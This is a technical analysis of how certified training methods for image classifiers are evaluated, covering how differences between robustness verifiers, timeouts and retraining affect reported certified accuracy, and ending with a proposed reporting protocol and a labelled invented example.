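Another benchmark encodes 100 Boolean formulas as small networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. Half of the formulas can be satisfied, and the designer knows which ones. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. The networks have a single hidden layer and at most 100 inputs, so the benchmark doesn't test the verifiers' code for convolutional layers.

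### Checking a certified accuracy score

The quickest way to check a verifier is to attack the images it has certified. One valid counterexample shows that a proof is false, and running the network on it once confirms that it is valid. Comparing only the totals is a much weaker check. Certified accuracy higher than adversarial accuracy means there is an error, but a lower certified accuracy can still include false proofs. An attack that finds no counterexamples is also limited evidence that the proofs are correct, as the planted counterexamples were designed to show.

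A verifier can also be wrong without any image being misclassified. ACT tests for this by running the network on sample inputs and checking whether its internal values stay within the limits the verifier calculated. A neuron that takes the value 3.1 when its upper limit is 3.0 exposes a bug, even if the final verdict is correct.

A second verifier helps most when it can find counterexamples that the first one missed. If it times out, it neither confirms nor refutes the first verifier's proof. Mao and colleagues' table shows that the tools certified different images in 15 cases, but it does not show whether either tool disproved an image that the other had certified. Their close agreement is therefore not a direct test of soundness.

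A stricter approach is to count only images that both tools certify. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, this would give 64.36%, 0.05 points below MN-BaB's score. The usual practice is to accept a proof from any tool in a cascade, so one faulty tool can add false proofs to the total. Requiring agreement offers less protection if the tools share code. For example, SuperSimple uses the bound-propagation library at the core of α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could affect both.

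A counterexample is easy to check independently, but most verifiers give no comparable evidence when they report that an image is robust. Ladner and colleagues write that a long-term goal for the competition is to require a proof with each such verdict. A separate program could then check the proof without relying on the verifier.

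## What happens when papers compare scores from different verifiers?

When authors compare their own scores from a strong verifier with published scores from a weak one, part of the apparent improvement comes from the verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this inflates newer methods' lead over the two oldest, IBP and CROWN-IBP training, by roughly 2 to 4 points. The effect is much smaller at 8/255, but the scores there are so close that it can still change which method ranks first.

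### Why authors quote old scores

Mao and colleagues say that authors often quote published numbers, even though the verifier and the budget differ, because verifying other people's networks takes a lot of computation. In their benchmark, training the six certified CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 took about 71 hours and verifying them took about 322 hours. De Palma reports that verification on ImageNet64, which has 50,000 test images, took up to 12 days.

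Re-verification also requires the original weights, which may not be public. When Müller and colleagues tried it in 2022, they found no code or networks for IBP-R, and no IBP-trained network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They found two published versions of the CROWN-IBP network, but neither matched the ordinary accuracy reported in the paper.

The remaining option is to retrain from the published settings, which often gives a different score. Mao and colleagues say that earlier authors trained with three random seeds and reported only the best result. Müller and colleagues, and De Palma, also quote the best score anyone had reached with each method on any architecture. A quoted score can therefore overstate an old method's performance as well as understate it, and only the verifier's effect has a predictable direction.

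### SABR's main table and its appendix

The paper that introduced SABR compares scores from different verifiers and also scores from the same verifier. In the main table, Müller and colleagues list their own MN-BaB scores beside scores from the literature. In an appendix, they run MN-BaB on the published networks they could find. They state that the original scores for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from interval bounds, while those for COLT, an older method that combines attacks with convex relaxations, came from an exact solver.

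| Radius | Training method | Main table | Appendix, all MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 60.5% | 61.02% | 66.17% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 52.85% | no network | – |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 58.19% | 59.58% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 62.57% | 65.76% |
| 8/255 | COLT | 27.5% | 27.60% | 31.81% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 34.97% | 35.30% | 35.43% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 33.38% | 33.18% | 33.33% |
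| 8/255 | SABR | 35.13% | 35.25% | 35.70% |

SABR's own scores differ slightly between the two columns, and so does its ordinary accuracy, so the columns probably describe different training runs.

At 2/255, SABR leads CROWN-IBP training by 8.9 points in the main table but by only 4.4 in the appendix. The verifier probably accounts for most of this change, but the mismatched checkpoint may account for some of it. The checkpoint's ordinary accuracy was 71.27% instead of the published 71.52%, which suggests a similar network. A rise of 4.2 points is also well within what MN-BaB can add to a network of this kind, since it added 7.2 points to the interval score of Mao and colleagues' CROWN-IBP-trained network.

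SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP is smaller than it looked, but no verifier could reverse it. The attack shows that at most 59.58% of the images can be robust for the CROWN-IBP-trained network, and MN-BaB proved 62.57% robust for the SABR-trained network.

The CROWN-IBP score at 8/255 falls from 33.38% to 33.18% with a more precise verifier, which can't happen when the network is fixed. The two scores are for different networks, because the main table takes its score from one paper and the appendix uses a network from another.

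The IBP-trained network at 8/255 gives the cleanest comparison because its ordinary accuracy is 48.94% in both tables. MN-BaB certified 33 more images than the published evaluation had, enough to turn SABR's lead of 0.16 points into a deficit of 0.05. Neither difference means much, because the ranges for true robust accuracy overlap: 35.30% to 35.43% for IBP training and 35.25% to 35.70% for SABR. When Mao and colleagues later trained SABR with three seeds at this radius, the standard deviation was also larger than either difference, at 0.62 points.

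In the main text, Müller and colleagues say that SABR has the highest certified and ordinary accuracy in every setting. In the appendix, they say that IBP training matches SABR's certified accuracy at 8/255, but with ordinary accuracy about 3 points lower. The appendix gives the better account, since SABR's advantage at 8/255 was in ordinary accuracy, which needs no verifier.

The widest gap in the main table, 10 points between SABR and IBP training at 2/255, went unchecked for lack of a network.

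### Splitting the benchmark's gain for IBP training

Mao and colleagues trained their own IBP network for that setting. It reached 55.99%, compared with the published 52.85%. Because they also measured its interval score, the gain of 3.14 points can be divided between training and verifier. Write $C_V(f)$ for the certified accuracy of network $f$ under verifier $V$. Then

$$C_{\text{MN-BaB}}(f_{\text{new}}) - C_{\text{IBP}}(f_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{C_{\text{IBP}}(f_{\text{new}}) - C_{\text{IBP}}(f_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better training}} + \underbrace{C_{\text{MN-BaB}}(f_{\text{new}}) - C_{\text{IBP}}(f_{\text{new}})}_{\text{stronger verifier}}.$$

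The new network's interval score is 54.22%, so better training contributes 1.37 points of the improvement and the stronger verifier, MN-BaB, contributes 1.77. If MN-BaB raised the old network's score by the same amount, more than half of the improvement would have been available without training a new network. This can't be tested without the old network's weights.

The share of the gain due to training is also less certain than the share due to the verifier. The new IBP networks averaged 55.32% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, so the network in the benchmark was fairly lucky. If MN-BaB adds the same 1.77 points to an average network, better training accounts for only about 0.7 points of the gain. But the old score was the best of three seeds, so comparing it with an average slightly understates the gain from the new training.

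A single training setting can affect these comparisons as much as the verifier does. When Mao and colleagues varied the strength of $\ell_1$ regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the IBP score at 2/255 ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%, and they used the best value.

By coincidence, CROWN-IBP training also gained 3.14 points, from 53.97% to 57.11%, but the gain divides very differently:

| Assumed verifier for the old score | Old score | New network, same verifier | New network, MN-BaB | Due to training | Due to verifier |
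|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP training, interval bounds | 52.85% | 54.22% | 55.99% | +1.37 | +1.77 |
| CROWN-IBP training, interval bounds | 53.97% | 49.92% | 57.11% | −4.05 | +7.19 |
| CROWN-IBP training, CROWN-IBP bounds | 53.97% | 54.86% | 57.11% | +0.89 | +2.25 |

If the old score came from interval bounds, as Müller and colleagues say, the new network scores lower than the old one by that measure (−4.05), and the change of verifier accounts for more than the whole gain. If the old score came from the tighter bounds that the method trains on, the change of verifier still accounts for over two thirds of the gain. The −4.05 is not evidence of worse training, because Mao and colleagues tuned for MN-BaB.

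The verifier also explains most of the change in the gap between methods. SABR's lead over IBP training at 2/255 fell from 9.99 points in the literature to 7.62 in the benchmark, a drop of 2.37. SABR's score in the literature already came from MN-BaB, so the 1.77 points that MN-BaB added for IBP training narrowed the gap. The other 0.60 points came from better training, which helped IBP training slightly more than SABR.

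The benchmark evaluates every certified-trained network with the same verifier, so its comparisons between methods are fair in that respect. Its comparison with the literature is not, because the published scores did not all come from that verifier. Mao and colleagues print old and new certified accuracies side by side and conclude that almost all the methods beat their published results by margins as large as those between successive algorithms. SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, whose old scores came from MN-BaB or OVAL, gain 0.77 to 1.23 points at 2/255, mostly because of training. The larger gains for IBP and CROWN-IBP training are not mostly due to training.

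They tried to separate the sources of improvement, but concluded that it was impossible to divide the credit between better tuning and their corrections to batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each layer's values. Their one example is IBP training on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3. The published score was 93.10%, the same settings gave 93.18% in their code, and tuning raised that to 93.80%. They did not measure the verifier's effect separately, although it is the easiest to isolate because changing the verifier requires no retraining.

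### Which of the 2026 gains could come from the verifier?

Kaulen and colleagues compare their α,β-CROWN scores, computed on much faster GPUs, with quoted scores from MN-BaB, OVAL and interval bounds. They use a 0.5-point threshold for a significant difference, without accounting for differences between verifiers.

Adversarial accuracy gives a way to check these gains. If a new score is higher than the old network's adversarial accuracy, a better network must be at least partly responsible. The table applies this test to the networks that Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with the benchmark:

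| Setting | Training method | Old score, MN-BaB | Most any verifier could give | New score, α,β-CROWN | Can the verifier explain the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 55.99% | No gain |
| | CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 57.28% | 60.94% | No |
| | SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 64.44% | Possibly |
| | MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 64.54% | Possibly |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 35.28% | 35.48% | 35.35% | Possibly |
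| | CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 32.77% | 34.41% | No |
| | SABR | 35.34% | 36.11% | 34.26% | No gain |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 36.02% | 35.27% | No gain |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.82% | 19.84% | 21.60% | No |
| | CROWN-IBP | 22.14% | 22.31% | 22.20% | Possibly |
| | SABR | 20.96% | 21.16% | 27.42% | No |
| | MTL-IBP | 27.73% | 28.49% | 30.67% | No |

Five of the nine gains are larger than any verifier could produce. The most striking is SABR's gain of 6.46 points on Tiny ImageNet, of which the verifier could account for at most 0.20. The evidence that earlier authors tuned these methods poorly is therefore strong on Tiny ImageNet and for CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10.

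The other four gains are at most 0.83 points, and "possibly" covers different cases. The verifier could explain the MTL-IBP gain at 2/255 if α,β-CROWN certified just 13 of the 328 images that MN-BaB left undecided. OVAL certified 10 images that MN-BaB missed on what appears to be the same network, so the change of verifier could easily account for the whole gain. For the SABR gain, α,β-CROWN would need to certify 83 of 195 undecided images. The verifier alone seems unlikely to account for that many, although a lucky seed or tuning on the test images could explain the rest of the gain.

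The choice of verifier can indirectly affect comparisons of ordinary accuracy, even though ordinary accuracy is measured without one. With a stronger verifier, researchers can choose a less regularised network, which has higher ordinary accuracy, and still report the same certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's ordinary accuracy rose by about one point at 2/255, while its certified accuracy barely changed. If MN-BaB gave the new network a lower certified accuracy than α,β-CROWN does, part of that gain would be due to the verifier.

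Kaulen and colleagues also compare their networks with the original publications, where the difference between verifiers is larger. For CROWN-IBP training at 2/255, they report 59.86%, 5.89 points above the published 53.97%. Müller and colleagues had already obtained 58.19% from the published checkpoint with MN-BaB, which reduces the gain to 1.67 points. For IBP training at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues report 55.54%, 2.69 points above the published 52.85%. That gain falls to about 0.9 points if a complete verifier would have added as much to the old network as MN-BaB added to Mao and colleagues' network. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues' 35.09% is slightly above the published 34.97% but below the 35.30% that the same published network reaches with MN-BaB.

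Mixing verifiers also affects the paper's check that its software reproduces earlier work. The check compares a CROWN score of 46.29% for the retrained SABR network at 2/255 with the published MN-BaB score of 62.84%. A table note mentions the different verifier, but the text calls the differences across methods negligible. For SABR at this radius, that is true only of the ordinary accuracies, 79.66% and 79.24%.

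Running α,β-CROWN on the benchmark's networks, whose weights Mao and colleagues had released, would have answered most of these questions. At the average times Kaulen and colleagues report, verifying one more network for each of the four methods at 2/255 would take about 370 hours, roughly a tenth of the about 3,880 hours they spent on complete verification in that setting.

### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

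Three recent papers show how much the evaluation still varies, though three are too few to show how common each practice is:

| | Mao and colleagues, 2025 | De Palma, 2026 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | MN-BaB | OVAL, with bounds like those of α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN, standard settings |
| Timeout per image | 1,000 s | 600 s | 1,000 s; 300 s for digits and extra architectures |
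| GPU | RTX 2080 Ti or L4, depending on the setting | Six models, from GTX 1080 Ti to A100 | H100 |
| Test images | 10,000; first 10 for adversarially trained networks | 10,000, or 50,000 for ImageNet64; first 500 for adversarially trained networks | 10,000 |
| Baselines retrained and verified again | All methods in the benchmark | CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, SABR and IBP-R | IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP |
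| Scores quoted from other papers | Yes, in a separate column | Yes, in an appendix table | Yes, for comparison with the literature |

The three papers each use a different verifier, and De Palma's timeout also differs from the others'. All three retrained their main baselines, a clear improvement on SABR's main table, but they still use quoted scores when claiming to advance the state of the art.

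De Palma's paper directly compares CC-IBP with his method, CC-Dist, which adds imitation of an adversarially trained network. For the main experiment, he switched off the imitation to get the baseline, trained both versions six times, and verified them with the same tool and timeout. At 2/255, certified accuracy averaged 64.43% with imitation and 63.51% without it, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Because both versions were tested with the same verifier, this is good evidence that the method works, though the mixture of GPUs could add some noise.

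The appendix table supports a weaker claim. One CC-Dist network scores 64.60%, and the best quoted rival, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network, scores 64.41%. The lead is 19 images, the two scores come from different verifiers with different timeouts, and 328 images are undecided for the MTL-IBP network. The table also lists CC-IBP at 63.78% from the original paper, which allowed 1,800 seconds per image, and at 63.50% from De Palma's own run, which allowed 600. These two evaluations of one method differ by more than CC-Dist's lead. CC-Dist's advantage in ordinary accuracy, 81.55% against 78.82%, is much more convincing.

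Retraining the baseline also corrected for poor tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, the best result quoted from the earlier paper on this family of losses had 38.71% ordinary accuracy, while De Palma's retuned CC-IBP network reached 41.28% and CC-Dist reached 43.78%. CC-Dist beat the retuned baseline by 2.5 points, but its gain over the quoted score would have been 5.1 points.

Papers also make copying errors when they quote scores. De Palma lists Mao and colleagues' CROWN-IBP-trained network at a radius of 2/255 with 67.60% ordinary and 53.97% certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues reported 57.11% certified accuracy, and 53.97% is the older literature score printed next to it. As a result, CROWN-IBP training is 2.2 points behind IBP training in De Palma's table, when it should be 0.9 points ahead. Kaulen and colleagues quote SABR's certified accuracy on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3 as 92.98%,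 but Müller and colleagues reported 93.40% and listed 92.98% for CROWN-IBP training. With the correct figure, the new SABR result of 93.43% is an improvement of 0.03 points instead of 0.45.

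## How should the verifier and compute budget be fixed for a fair comparison?

A fair comparison requires running the same verifiers on every network, with the same limits and hardware, and tuning every training method for that evaluation. How strong the verifiers should be depends on the claim. A robustness claim is that one network stays correct over the whole perturbation set for more images than another. A provability claim is that a named verifier certifies more images for one network than for another within a named budget. An efficiency claim is that one network reaches a given certified accuracy with less compute than another. The same two networks can rank differently on each claim.

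### One strong verifier for every network

Mao and colleagues evaluated all their certified-trained networks with the same cascade of verifiers, ending in MN-BaB with 1,000 seconds per image. Among evaluations that give a single score, this comes closest to true robust accuracy, because extra computation with a sound verifier can only raise the score towards it. Using the same cascade for every network also removes differences between verifiers from the comparison.

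The drawback is that a score alone hides what the proofs cost. From the running times that Mao and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, we can work out the cost of each certificate:

| Training method | Certified accuracy | Verification time | GPU seconds per certified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 36 hours | 23 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 53 hours | 33 |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 31 hours | 18 |
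| SABR | 63.61% | 44 hours | 25 |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 83 hours | 47 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 75 hours | 42 |

MTL-IBP scores highest, with 80 more images certified than SABR, but its verification took 31 hours longer. TAPS ranks only fourth, yet its certificates took the least compute under this cascade. The IBP-trained network's 36 hours are also misleading, since nearly all of that time went into raising its score from 54.57% to 55.99%.

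Even with a strong verifier, certified accuracy understates the robustness of networks that are hard to verify. At 2/255, the wide CNN7 that Ladner and colleagues describe has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier times out on it so often that it may still be the more robust of the two.

### Cheap verification

Kaulen and colleagues want certified training to aim for verification that needs little compute, "rather than maximising the number of additionally verifiable instances" with ever longer timeouts. They warn that current evaluation practice could restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters. They also found that much shorter timeouts were enough to identify good training settings.

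Ladner and colleagues argue that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can obtain the proofs within a reasonable budget. One benchmark in their competition has a total limit of 1.5 hours for 180 instances, or 30 seconds each. Its designers chose short timeouts to encourage fast verification, because proofs that take days are hard to justify in safety-critical work.

The argument is strongest for a system that has to certify its prediction on every new image, because it has to run the verifier each time. Interval bounds take about two forward passes and might be fast enough for a camera feed, but a 100-second search would not be. Someone who only wants to choose the most robust of several networks verifies them once, so they can use a much slower verifier.

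A comparison under a low compute budget needs to specify the verifier and its limits, because interval bounds, CROWN and 100 seconds of branch and bound on an H100 could all count as low-compute and can rank the same networks differently. On the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, interval bounds rank the IBP-trained network above the MTL-IBP one, even though the MTL-IBP network is more robust. That ranking is wrong as a measure of robustness but correct as a measure of what can be proved with interval bounds alone.

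### Each method with its own verifier

Training adapts a network to particular bounds, so a verifier that uses different bounds can undercount its robust images. *Cascading Robustness Verification* gives the example of a digit classifier trained using semidefinite programming (SDP), a convex relaxation that is usually tighter and slower than an LP. An LP verifier certified 14% of the test images and an SDP verifier certified 22%, while an attack showed that at most 48% could be robust. Running the LP verifier first and then the SDP verifier on the remaining images certified 36%.

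Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the two verifiers apparently certified entirely different images. In theory the SDP verifier should have matched the combination, but its solver failed to converge on some images. The combination was also faster, taking 72 minutes compared with 156 for SDP alone. These results are a good reason to include each method's preferred verifier in the evaluation, but not to reserve it for that method. If every network goes through the same cascade, none loses certificates because its preferred verifier is missing.

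Using a different verifier for each method mixes the effects of training and verification. If interval bounds verify the IBP-trained network and MN-BaB verifies the MTL-IBP network, MTL-IBP leads by 10.19 points, compared with 8.42 when MN-BaB verifies both. The mixed comparison is defensible if it also reports compute: IBP with interval bounds certifies 54.22% of the images using the equivalent of about 20,000 forward passes, and MTL-IBP with MN-BaB certifies 64.41% using 75 GPU-hours. These figures help someone choose a complete system, but they don't show which training method is better.

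Sometimes no common verifier exists. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its certificates apply to the vote rather than the underlying network, and they hold with high probability rather than certainty. In a preliminary comparison by Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best smoothed classifier had 51.98% certified accuracy and 65.47% ordinary accuracy, while MTL-IBP had 64.41% and 78.82%. A fair report should also include the probability of a false certificate and the number of noisy copies, because a smoothed classifier needs many copies even for an ordinary prediction.

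### A curve instead of a single score

Authors can avoid choosing one budget by plotting certified accuracy against the time allowed. This usually needs no extra runs. If the log records how long the verifier took to settle each image, one run with a 1,000-second limit gives the approximate certified accuracy at every shorter limit. It is approximate because some tools may change their search strategy when the limit changes.

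A curve can be more informative than a ranking, as the IBP-trained and MTL-IBP networks illustrate. The IBP-trained network has higher certified accuracy with interval and CROWN-IBP bounds, but the MTL-IBP network has higher certified accuracy with MN-BaB. Their curves must cross somewhere between CROWN-IBP bounds and the full MN-BaB budget, and a log of the MN-BaB run would show where.

However, a curve for one network is not a curve for its training method. For a budget $B$, the best that method $M$ can do is

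$$C_M(B) = \max_{\theta} \; C_B(f_{M,\theta}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the training settings, $f_{M,\theta}$ is the resulting network and $C_B$ is its certified accuracy within the budget. Since IBP training is one of MTL-IBP's settings, MTL-IBP's best possible curve should be at least as high as that of IBP training at every budget. The crossing is thus a property of two networks that Mao and colleagues tuned for MN-BaB. A curve for the methods would require new tuning at several budgets, which few groups could afford at more than two or three points.

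### Which evaluation fits which claim?

| Claim about X and Y | Evidence needed | Must the verifier be the same? |
|---|---|---|
| X is more robust | X's certified accuracy is above Y's adversarial accuracy | No, if all the verifiers are sound |
| X is easier to certify within a budget | X's certified accuracy is higher by more than chance variation | Yes, with the same settings, timeout and hardware |
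| X is cheaper to certify | X reaches the same certified accuracy with less compute | No, if the report counts all the compute |

A proof of robustness is valid whichever sound tool found it, so a robustness claim can still hold if the verifier changes. A strong verifier and a strong attack support such a claim best because they narrow the range for true robust accuracy. Only a provability claim really depends on a shared verifier. For a claim about compute, it is legitimate to use a verifier that needs little compute or a different verifier for each method, because the efficiency of the proofs is part of the claim.

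One strong cascade with a log of running times seems the best default for a paper that introduces a new training method. It supports claims about both robustness and provability, and readers can use the log to check whether the advantage holds under a shorter timeout. A paper whose main selling point is fast certification should instead tune and test for a fast verifier from the start.

### A protocol for certified training papers

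1. State the claim before running the experiments. Specify whether it concerns robustness, provability or cost, and whether it is about particular networks or about training methods.

2. Verify the baselines again. Use released weights where they exist, as they do for the networks of Mao and colleagues. Otherwise, retrain the baseline and check its ordinary accuracy against the published value. Put quoted scores in a separate column and name their verifiers.

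3. Fix the tool version, settings, cascade, timeout, hardware and test images. The timeout should cover all stages of the cascade and all rival classes. Kaulen and colleagues give the exact commit of their bound-propagation library, and Ladner and colleagues have published the competition's evaluation platform, which other groups can run on their own servers.

4. Tune every method for the same verifier on held-out data, with the same number of trials. CROWN can produce a shortlist, but its ranking can be unreliable at small radii, so the complete verifier should make the final choice. Then retrain the chosen settings with new seeds, since a search that trains each setting only once favours lucky runs.

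5. Report ordinary accuracy, adversarial accuracy, the interval, CROWN and complete scores, and the number of undecided images. Also report the compute for tuning, training and verification. For MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues spent about 1,577 hours on the search and 208 on complete verification, so the verification time alone would leave out most of the cost.

6. Release the weights and the verdict for each image, with the running time and any counterexample. Other researchers can then attack the certified images to look for false proofs, or try a new verifier only on the undecided ones. For the benchmark's MTL-IBP network at 2/255, that means running it on 328 images instead of 10,000.

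7. Claim a ranking only where the brackets and the variation between seeds permit it.

Step 4 should also take account of ordinary accuracy, because comparing a single pair of networks can mislead. At 2/255, the highest certified accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues found were nearly equal, at 64.61% for MTL-IBP and 64.49% for SABR. But one SABR network had 81.96% ordinary accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy, while the MTL-IBP network with the highest ordinary accuracy on its front had 81.54% and 62.82%. SABR therefore looks better for someone who wants ordinary accuracy near 82%. Comparing whole trade-off fronts reveals this difference, and comparing networks with similar ordinary accuracy is a substitute that takes less compute.

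For step 7, a robustness claim about two networks requires brackets that don't overlap. For a provability claim about two methods, with $K$ training seeds each, a reasonable test is

$$|\bar C_X - \bar C_Y| \;>\; t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_X^2 + s_Y^2}{K}},$$

where $\bar C$ is a method's mean certified accuracy and $s$ is its standard deviation across seeds. At the usual 5% level, $t$ is about 2.8 for three seeds and 2.3 for five. In the results of Mao and colleagues at 2/255, MTL-IBP and SABR averaged 64.00% and 63.62% over three seeds. The difference is 0.38 points and the threshold is 0.69, so the data don't support a ranking. This test covers variation between seeds on a fixed test set. A claim about new images also has to allow for the sampling error of the test set.

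### An invented comparison

Suppose the authors of a new method, Y, compare it with an older method, X, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They tune both for a complete verifier with a 1,000-second timeout, train each with five seeds and verify all 10,000 test images. The numbers below are invented. All but the last two rows describe one network per method, from a seed that the authors chose in advance:

| | Method X | Method Y |
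|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 72.0% | 79.0% |
| Interval bounds | 55.0% | 3.0% |
| CROWN | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| Complete verifier, 100 seconds | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| Complete verifier, 1,000 seconds | 60.9% | 63.2% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 61.3% | 66.8% |
| Undecided after 1,000 seconds | 40 images | 360 images |
| Verification time, 100-second limit | 4 hours | 23 hours |
| Verification time, 1,000-second limit | 17 hours | 130 hours |
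| Five-seed mean, 100 seconds | 60.3% ± 0.4 | 60.8% ± 0.5 |
| Five-seed mean, 1,000 seconds | 60.7% ± 0.4 | 63.0% ± 0.5 |

Y would have led X by 8.2 points if the comparison had used X's old interval score of 55.0%. Verifying X again reduces the lead to 2.3 points.

Y's network is more robust on this test set because its certified accuracy of 63.2% is higher than the 61.3% that X's network would reach if all its undecided images were robust. If X's adversarial accuracy were 64.0% instead, the brackets would overlap and this conclusion would no longer follow, even though Y would still have the higher certified accuracy.

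Whether Y leads in provability depends on the timeout. With five seeds and these standard deviations, the threshold for a clear difference is about 0.7 points. Y's mean lead is 2.3 points at 1,000 seconds, well above the threshold, but 0.5 points at 100 seconds, below it. The results support the claim that Y gives more certificates within 1,000 seconds, but they show no clear difference within 100 seconds.

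With CROWN alone, X leads by 9 points, but both methods were tuned for complete verification. Suppose retuning both for CROWN gives 58.4% for X and 58.6% for Y. Then X's lead came from the tuning, and neither method has a demonstrated advantage under CROWN. Without retuning, we could conclude only that X's existing network is easier for CROWN to certify than Y's.

X's network reaches 60.5% certified accuracy after 4 hours of verification, while Y's needs 23 hours to reach 61.0%. Training may add to the difference. If one training run takes 3 hours for X and 10 for Y, a 50-run search takes 150 hours for X and 500 for Y. X is the better choice when about 60% is enough, unless Y's extra 7 points of ordinary accuracy are worth the added time. A target of 63% requires Y, because no verifier could certify more than 61.3% for X's network.

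### A version for small compute budgets

A group with one GPU can reduce verification time most by shortening the timeout. With a 100-second timeout, verifying each of Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 21 hours on an H100. Testing 1,000 random images instead of 10,000 would reduce this to about 2 hours, but the certified accuracy would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

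Sampling only the difficult images is more precise. Interval bounds, CROWN and a quick attack take little time, so the group can run them on the whole test set and use branch and bound only on a random sample of the images they leave open. Let $C_{\text{fast}}$ be the share of images that the fast verifiers certify, $g$ the share still open, and $q$ the share of $m$ sampled images that branch and bound certifies. Then

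$$C \approx C_{\text{fast}} + g\,q, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx g\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}}.$$

For Y's network, CROWN certifies 49%. Suppose the attack leaves 18% of the images open, and branch and bound certifies 200 of 300 images sampled from these within 100 seconds each. The estimated certified accuracy on the full test set is then 61.0%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The 300 runs take at most 8.3 hours. Ordinary random sampling would require about 5,000 images, half the test set, for the same precision.

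Tuning can also take less compute. Kaulen and colleagues compared their full search for MTL-IBP, which trained 300 networks per setting, with a sweep over 20 values of the coefficient. The sweep kept the other settings from the original paper. With CROWN as the verifier, the full search was competitive at both CIFAR-10 radii and could do better at 2/255. A sweep is therefore a reasonable substitute when good published settings exist, but it could disadvantage a method that nobody has tuned well. For a full search, they advise shortening the timeout before reducing the number of trials. For SABR on Tiny ImageNet, going from 50 to 75 trials per seed still enlarged the area under the trade-off front by 7%.

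A smaller network saves time at both stages. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search took 114 hours with the five-layer CNN5 and 237 hours with CNN7. But a ranking on CNN5 may not hold for CNN7.

The short timeout is most harmful in the invented comparison, where it lowers Y's certified accuracy by 2.2 points and X's by only 0.4. Y's certified accuracy is then 61.0%, below X's adversarial accuracy of 61.3%, so the group can no longer show that Y's network is more robust. Allowing 1,000 seconds for each of the roughly 100 sampled images still unresolved would take at most another 28 hours and could restore that conclusion, with little more than a quarter of the compute needed for full verification. With only one seed per method, though, the conclusion would apply only to those two networks, not to the methods that produced them.
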